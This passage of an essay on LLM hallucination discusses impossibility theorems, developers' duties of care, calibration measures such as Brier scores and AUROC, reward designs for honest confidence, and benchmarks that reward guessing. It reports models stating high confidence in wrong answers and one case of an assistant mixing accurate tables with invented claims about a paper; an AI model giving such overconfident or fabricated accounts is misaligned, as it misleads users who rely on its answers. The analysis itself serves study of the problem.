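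If the model instead rates a true statement as an error, it rarely writes that statement, and all such statements together make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. But a well-calibrated model has about the same share of its output below the threshold as the training text does. True statements make up little of that share, so the rest must be false.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise the developer could improve the model's predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training can make δ much larger, and then the bound may no longer imply any errors. For example, a model might answer "I don't know" to every question, when 90% of the replies in its training data are dates. It wrongly rejects all the true dates, which make up 45% of the quiz, so 2 · err_iiv is 0.90. But δ is also 0.90, because all of the model's output lies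 above the threshold and only 10% of the training replies do. The bound is therefore below zero, which is correct because the model never says anything false.

The bound also depends on why the model does badly in the quiz. A model that relies only on its training data can't know a birthday missing from that data, but other errors have causes that developers can change. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3; the correct answer is 1. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard for them. A model that handled individual letters better could get both the quiz and the question right. The bound would still hold, but the minimum error rate it sets would be lower.

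For arbitrary facts, the newer result leads to the same conclusion as the earlier one. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support this relationship. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times in the training data.

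### Ways out and what they cost

A model can avoid some errors by staying close to what it has seen. Suppose it has seen the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 and must produce more numbers of the same kind. The number 6 is valid if the rule is "even numbers" but not if it is "powers of two". If the model writes only powers of two, it will be right under either rule but may leave out most of the valid numbers. Kalai and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid output.

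This is less of a problem for a factual question than for a request for varied stories. The tenant who asks about her notice period needs one correct answer, and it doesn't matter whether the assistant could have produced every other correct sentence about leases. Users lose out when a cautious assistant gives no answer about an unusual lease.

Abstention is a more direct way to avoid false answers, and OpenAI itself points to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the 2025 paper, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The post also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. The two statements are compatible, since an assistant that says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question is neither accurate nor hallucinating.

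OpenAI supports this with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Users of the newer model would receive 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer right ones. The models differ in other ways too, so declining to answer may not explain the whole improvement, but given these figures, it is hard to argue that the older model's error rate was unavoidable.

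Even so, OpenAI's claim needs a qualification, because a model that abstains whenever it is uncertain still gives false answers when it is highly confident in something false. Abstention rules out hallucinations only if the model abstains on everything it might get wrong, which could be a great deal.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows that a program that never errs must abstain on some questions that do have a proof or a refutation. He considers programs that can reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to questions in a formal theory, such as a standard theory of arithmetic. Some statements are provable in the theory, others are refutable, and some are neither. No program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and abstain only on the rest. Its "yes" answers would form a set that contains all the provable statements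 and none of the refutable ones, and logicians proved decades ago that no program can compute such a set.

The theorem covers the worst case, and Imamura says it doesn't estimate how often real assistants hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to simpler theories. A program can settle every question in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, although this can take an impractically long time. Questions about notice periods and standard drug doses are nothing like those in the theorem, so it gives developers little excuse if their assistants fail to answer them.

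Bowen Xu worries more about everyday usefulness. If a system learns that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, people expect it to work out that twice 1 is 2, even if it has never seen that sum. A system that answered only from its records would be little better than a database. Xu therefore argues that any system that has to generalise in a changing world will make some errors, just as people do. This means developers can't guarantee the answers to new questions, but it doesn't justify presenting those answers as guaranteed.

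Retrieval, in which an assistant looks up information before it answers, changes which facts are available to it. A birthday that appears once in the training data may be easy to find on the web. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli say that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives outside information about the correct answers, though they say how well this works at scale is an open question. Retrieval can't supply a birthday that nobody has published, and the page it finds may be wrong.

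It also makes some errors harder to excuse. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, since its answer could be checked against the document and the mistakes removed. Bing's assistant linked to an article about Boris Johnson and Donald Trump and mixed up the two men, even though the facts were in the article. Neither the once-only theorem nor the diagonal argument makes an error like that unavoidable.

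### Which duty the theorems defeat

According to the principle that "ought implies can", associated with Immanuel Kant, nobody has a duty to do something they can't do. To apply this to developers, we need to distinguish two kinds of duty. A duty of result is a duty to achieve an outcome, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel. A duty of conduct is a duty to take reasonable care towards an outcome. A surgeon, for example, must operate competently but doesn't promise that the patient will recover.

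A duty to give the public an assistant that answers every question and never says anything false would be a duty of result. If the theorems are right that nobody can build such an assistant, and ought implies can, then nobody owes one, and developers can defend themselves against this duty by saying that some false answers are unavoidable.

Even if some false answers are unavoidable, developers can still owe users correct answers for some tasks. An airline could limit its chatbot to 50 questions about its own refund rules, have its staff write and check the answers, and make the program display them word for word. It could then reasonably promise that the answers match the rules. The impossibility results depend on an endless supply of questions or on facts that the model can't learn, and neither condition applies to this chatbot. A company that offers answers about everything has chosen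 a task for which it can't make that promise.

The defence also fails if it moves from "some false answers are unavoidable" to "this false answer was unavoidable". If the law sets the tenant's notice period and many websites repeat it, the theorem about facts seen only once doesn't cover the assistant's mistake. Where a theorem does set a minimum error rate, say 18% for some type of question, and a base model gets 30% wrong, at least part of the extra 12 percentage points may be avoidable. The first 18 points are unavoidable only while the model stays calibrated in the way the theorem assumes, and the finished assistant could have said "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer.

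A developer's own choices can also weaken the excuse. A passer-by who can't swim has no duty to jump into a lake to save someone. A lifeguard who can't swim is at fault for having taken the job, even though he couldn't swim when the emergency came either. A developer that offers an assistant for every topic, knowing it will fail on some, is a little like the lifeguard, though the comparison is too harsh if the assistant is useful and the developer is open about where it tends to fail.

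### What careful conduct requires

Developers who can't prevent every false answer still owe users reasonable care, because they can control how they act. A court in Hangzhou, China, took this approach when it judged a chatbot's provider by the care it had taken and not by the false answer alone. Reasonable care includes reducing avoidable errors, signalling the uncertainty that remains, and not marketing the assistant for uses beyond its abilities.

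To reduce avoidable errors, a developer first has to find out why they happen. Bowen Xu separates answers that contradict the training data from answers that result from generalising wrongly to new cases, and he regards the first kind as correctable in principle. He classes facts that have changed since training separately, as outdated knowledge, which a developer can often correct by letting the assistant look up current information. The duty to reduce errors doesn't require unlimited spending, but a developer that ignores a cheap and effective method can't excuse the errors it would have prevented by citing a theorem that some errors are unavoidable.

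A company's efforts to reduce false answers leave evidence, which helps answer the objection that a duty of conduct is too weak because a company can always say it tried. An examiner can compare its error rates with those of similar models, ask which known methods it tested and why it rejected them, and check whether any theorem predicts the kinds of errors that remain. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and of tests that reward guessing, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in attributing part of the problem to tests that the whole industry uses. But their explanation also makes it harder for OpenAI to call its models' errors inevitable, because developers choose many of the tests they train towards.

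Developers can still have a duty to signal uncertainty even if a model can't tell which of its answers are false. A weather forecaster can give a useful 30% chance of rain without knowing whether it will rain. The theorems about base models assume that the models' probabilities roughly match the frequencies in real text, so the models that must make these errors also hold some information about uncertainty. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected a model's hallucinations using its internal state, its probabilities or extra questions.

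Getting a model to say "probably" when that information warrants it is a separate task, and post-training can make the model worse at it. No warning system will be perfect, either. Bowen Xu points out that a second model trained to detect false answers also has to generalise to new cases, so it will sometimes be wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations by checking itself. The duty to signal uncertainty is therefore also a duty of conduct. A developer that used a good method and missed some errors has a defence that one that gave no signal lacks.

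The theorems also bear on what developers may encourage people to do. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a language model for automatic decisions in safety-critical settings without outside aids such as human control, a knowledge base or programmed restrictions. Their diagonal argument alone doesn't establish this, since it doesn't show how often a model errs in a particular hospital or factory. But a developer that says errors are inevitable when someone complains can't consistently sell the same product as one people can trust without checking. If it believes errors are inevitable, it should say so before people rely on the answers.

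Finally, "ought implies can" limits blame but doesn't settle who should pay. The law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. In some legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal must pay for the injuries it causes even if the keeper took every precaution. A society could likewise require developers to compensate users for some unavoidable false answers, because developers profit from the product and can spread the cost across their customers. The impossibility of perfect accuracy is not a good reason to reject such a rule, though there may be others, such as its effect on prices or free services.

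## Can a system show how sure it is?

A developer can owe users a meaningful signal of doubt only if the system can produce one. A weather forecaster can test her forecasts by counting how often it rained on days when she gave a 30% chance of rain. Researchers test language models in much the same way, using questions with known answers.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns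 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence figures to decide which answers to check.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both properties. Write the confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Then:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

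Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 700 are right. The squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, for each right answer and 0.95², or 0.9025, for each wrong one. The score is the average, 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. If the model had stated 70% each time, the score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The 70% figure matches the model's overall accuracy, but users still can't tell from it which 300 answers to doubt.

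Now suppose the model states 90% confidence in 600 of the answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% confidence in the other 400, of which 160 are right. It still gets 700 right and is calibrated, but its score falls to 0.15. The user now knows that 240 of the 300 errors are among the 400 low-confidence answers.

Researchers also measure the two properties separately. For calibration, they can use expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is 0.25 for the model that always states 95% and zero for the other two. For discrimination, they usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting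 gives 1.

The imaginary developer in the argument about blame sorted 100 answers into 80 that looked secure and 20 that looked doubtful, with 8 of the 10 errors among the doubtful ones. That sorting would have an AUROC of 0.83. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. Researchers have therefore achieved sorting this accurate, but it is near the top of the usual range.

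A model's ability to tell its correct answers from its errors is far from perfect. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), Yona and colleagues found that a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold 52% of its correct ones. They suspect that models lack the information to separate truths from errors completely. If a developer marks doubtful answers instead of withholding them, users keep the correct ones but have to judge for themselves which to trust.

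### Where a confidence figure comes from

Suppose a developer wants to know how far to trust its assistant's answer that a tenant must give one month's notice. The developer could start with the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the developer can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as confidence in each option. Open questions are harder because the same claim can be worded in several ways, such as "one month", "a month" and "1 month", which split its probability.

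Models that reason in writing before they answer create another difficulty. Their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they state it, so they give the words of that answer a probability close to 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that these probabilities separated one model's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. One way round both difficulties is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability it gives to the word "true".

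The developer could instead ask the same question 20 times and see how often the replies agree. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) obtained an average AUROC of 0.79 with it across 30 combinations of model and task, according to Yona and colleagues. The method requires many extra runs for each question, and it measures consistency rather than truth. If an outdated notice period appears on hundreds of websites, a model may repeat it in all 20 replies.

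Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model's answer is right. The probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Probes tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a probe's calibration error rose from 0.10 on the kind of question it was trained on to 0.38 on others.

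The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works even for outsiders, who often cannot see a commercial model's token probabilities. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the researcher phrased the request. Hedging words such as "probably" need no special request and suit ordinary conversation, but they are vague. Yona and colleagues also point out that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person, regardless of how uncertain its own answer is.

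In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training had harmed the model's calibration. Damani and colleagues explain that this can happen when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, because a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a well-founded answer and admitting doubt brings no reward. Post-training doesn't harm every measure of confidence equally, though. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence percentages stated by post-trained models were better calibrated than the same models' token probabilities.

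### How well recent models do when asked

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines the models' overconfidence on hard tests, such as logic problems from the American law-school entrance exam, with their underconfidence on easy science questions. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people. The simplest explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than confidence. A model that always states about 80% confidence will be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

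To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to predict the age at death. Each model also stated the chance that its guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the real figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason in writing before answering stated an average of 53.5%, close to the real figure of 54.2%. The other models stated 66.5%, when the real figure was 52.8%.

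*ConfidenceBench* covers 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some are deliberately unanswerable for anyone who wasn't there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, so calibration doesn't simply improve with each release. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. Despite its low score, Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all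 four categories of question.

Newer systems differ just as much. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models folders of invented financial documents and asked questions that required combining facts from several of them. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right 94.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as it claimed, but when its confidence was in the eighties, it was right only 65% of the time.

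The test had just 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic marking also exaggerated the overconfidence, because it sometimes rejected a correct answer for its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under more lenient marking, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% fell from 72% to about 50% across six models.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs and found similarly mixed results. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's calibration error was only 0.008, but most other models were badly overconfident. Errors at that level do the most damage because users are least likely to check those answers.

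### What readers actually see

In all these tests the researchers asked for a number, which few ordinary users do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined what models write when they aren't asked for one. The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, using 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such an expression, the share rose to 65%, but most of the models used phrases such as "I'm certain" more often than phrases such as "I'm not sure".

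These phrases carried some information. Confident answers, with phrases such as "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. But a reader who accepted the confident answers would still have been wrong almost half the time.

An assistant that leaves out phrases about its confidence comes across as sure of everything it says. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies from an imaginary assistant and asked whether they would rely on each reply or look the answer up. They chose to rely on the reply about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and just as often when it was a plain one such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

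In a 50-round game with new players, who got feedback on every choice, Marvin's early overconfidence hurt players' later choices. Players who saw five confident but wrong replies in the first 20 rounds chose correctly in only 86% of the later rounds, even though Marvin's wording matched its accuracy by then. Players who instead saw five correct but needlessly hedged replies recovered to 98%.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to post-training. They tested a publicly available reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score answers during another model's training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters hadn't favoured expressions of certainty, but they had marked hedges down. A developer could correct for this by training its raters or changing the mix of examples. The results are for models from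 2023, and newer ones may hedge more, but the incentive to avoid hedging remains wherever raters prefer answers without visible doubt.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about confidence is lost between the model and the reader. They chose questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and law, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

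The models' internal confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 for the first two models and 0.78 for the third. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than chance, so the explanations conveyed little of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

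In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied how long the explanations were. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". A developer that lengthens answers to make them seem more helpful may therefore also lead readers to trust them too much.

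Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Because this analysis selected from existing data, it shows what honest wording could do, but not whether it has worked in a product. Participants still got no better at answering the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. The tenant would be in the same position if the assistant said it was unsure without telling her where to check.

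### Training a model to state honest odds

If rewarding only correct answers teaches models to ignore doubt, a developer can change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model produce an answer and a confidence figure, and then score it as follows:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part in brackets is the Brier score for a single answer.

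To see why honesty pays, let p be the real chance that an answer is right and q the confidence that the model states. With probability p, the model earns 1 − (1 − q)². Otherwise it earns −q². The average reward is therefore

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The final term is a penalty that is zero only when q equals p, so stating the real chance always gives the highest average score. The other term, p², grows with p, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If "one month" has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, and stating 95% scores about 0.24. The model isn't given p, but it learns over thousands of attempts which kinds of answer tend to fail.

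A scoring rule is called proper if honest confidence gives the best average score, but not every proper rule works here. If the developer rewarded only the Brier part, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and score perfectly. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this, as long as the scoring rule's penalty is limited. The logarithmic rule is also proper, but its penalty has no limit. Even with the reward for correctness, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average under this rule, less than the zero a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

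Damani and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions so that the model couldn't properly answer them all. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, produced 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which means the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with the new reward produced 62.1% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

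Much of this improvement came from the reward itself rather than from instructions to analyse uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

On six other sets of questions, the gains were smaller. The calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that couldn't all be true. The experiment used one small model and questions whose answers a program could check, so it doesn't show how well a leading assistant would do on a question about a lease. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same Brier reward, but draws on the confidence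 the model expresses while it reasons as well as in its final prediction. Developers can no longer say that nobody knows how to train for calibration, though the results don't yet carry over well to new subjects.

### Long answers

A single confidence figure works for one fact, such as the length of a notice period, but someone reading a page of advice needs to know which claims are least certain. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. Giving 36% for the whole page would be honest but misleading, because nearly every claim on it is probably true, while giving 95% would hide the fact that the page probably contains an error.

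Sánchez describes a case from September 2026, when Fable 5 was helping him write his paper. It gave him accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the paper, including that the paper contained no test of long chains of evidence. The tone didn't obviously differ between the tables and the invented claims, and he noticed the problem only because the account didn't fit what he knew about the experiment. This single incident doesn't show how often such mixtures occur, but it does show why he wants a system to tie each statement to its evidence instead of giving the whole answer one score.

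Yona and colleagues mostly set long answers aside, but they suggest marking doubt locally, on a particular date or line of code, so that the rest of the text stays readable. This partly answers the complaint that constant hedging tires users. Training a model to do this is harder than training it on short answers, because a person or program has to split the text into claims and check each one before a Brier reward can apply. Sorting correct claims from incorrect ones may also be harder. Yona and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies.

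They also propose a more modest goal called faithful uncertainty. A model meets it if the doubt it expresses matches how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Developers can test this without knowing the correct answers, so it is practical for subjects that have no answer key. But a model that confidently repeats the same falsehood every time would also count as faithful. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge will remove them. The tenant has to pay the extra rent whether or not the wrong answer was faithful, so faithfulness is a useful minimum but doesn't replace checking confidence against facts.

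### The duty this supports

Models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones to some degree, so developers owe users confidence signals that vary with the reliability of the answer. Reasonable care means using the best signal they can get at a sensible cost, and testing it separately on hard and easy questions and on different subjects. Otherwise, overconfidence about leases and underconfidence about capital cities could cancel out in an overall average, making the signal look more reliable than it is.

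Even if a model is well calibrated, its developer hasn't met this duty if readers misunderstand how confident the answers are. People treat unqualified statements as confident ones, so a developer should reserve them for answers that its tests show to be secure, and should test the wording on ordinary readers as well as on the model. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend showing uncertainty in "structured rather than cosmetic form". A small coloured badge that looks the same beside good and bad answers would be cosmetic. They also warn of "uncertainty laundering", in which people turn a weakly supported output into a polished document and the original doubt disappears. An assistant that drafts the tenant's letter to her landlord should therefore show its doubt about the notice period beside the draft, so that she can see it before she sends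 the letter.

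## When should a system say that it does not know?

An assistant that is 60% sure of the tenant's notice period can state it, state it with a warning, or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it avoids giving her a wrong answer, but more often than not it withholds a correct one. Whether it should do so depends on how bad a wrong answer would be for her compared with no answer.

### The threshold rule

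Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

To make answering worthwhile only above some chance t, set the penalty L at t/(1 − t). Answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t. The p × t terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

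If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the assistant should say "I don't know". At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 on average, and one with a 1% chance scores 0.01. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold t is zero, and a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

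### Why accuracy rankings reward guessing

Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 64 to 60, even though it gives 36 false answers and the first gives none. Kalai and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain why false answers survive post-training.

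They then checked ten influential tests for this kind of grading. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies out of 10, but its instructions may still favour guessing. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

These scores influence which training data, methods and finished models a developer chooses. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that one more specialised hallucination test would change much while hundreds of others reward guessing. They propose changing the main tests instead, using "open-rubric" questions that state how answers will be scored. A question might specify, for example, that a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain, as students do when they know how an exam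 will be marked.

Telling a model whether to guess helps separate what it knows from how readily it guesses. OpenAI's o4-mini had narrowly beaten a more cautious successor on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues used the same test to compare o4-mini with GPT-5-mini. With no scoring stated, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the question told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini had led because it guessed more often and not because it knew more.

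### The experiment in *Nature*

A test can also discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces false answers. To show this, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows the average score per question without and with the safeguard.

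| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced false answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer competing in an accuracy ranking would have reason to leave it out. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every score. The middle column is the weakest evidence for this, because abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty. For those questions, the researchers changed the safeguard so that each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

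Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by abstaining every time, which means they were badly overconfident even after being told the penalty.

The experiment, in which nobody retrained a model, shows what the incentives are but not whether developers would respond to them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that a test without a stated rubric is closer to real use, because ordinary users rarely state a threshold. The tenant, for example, won't tell the assistant that a wrong answer is three times as bad as a right one is good.

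### How current models behave

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely followed ranking, already penalises errors. It tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer loses nothing, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

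Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and his colleagues work, launched a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with older ones, but the change lowered most models' scores.

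The same page reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and score of 54 imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% right, but its score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would score 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, while a model that never answered would score 0.

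A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper explains how this can happen. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

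Other tests instead ask questions that have no answer, such as a sum with a number missing or a question that assumes something false. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of such questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so its exact size is uncertain.

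Later studies also suggest that reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions tended to be better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions tended to be better at answering. The reasoning versions also wrote at length on questions where they should have stopped. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions to robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

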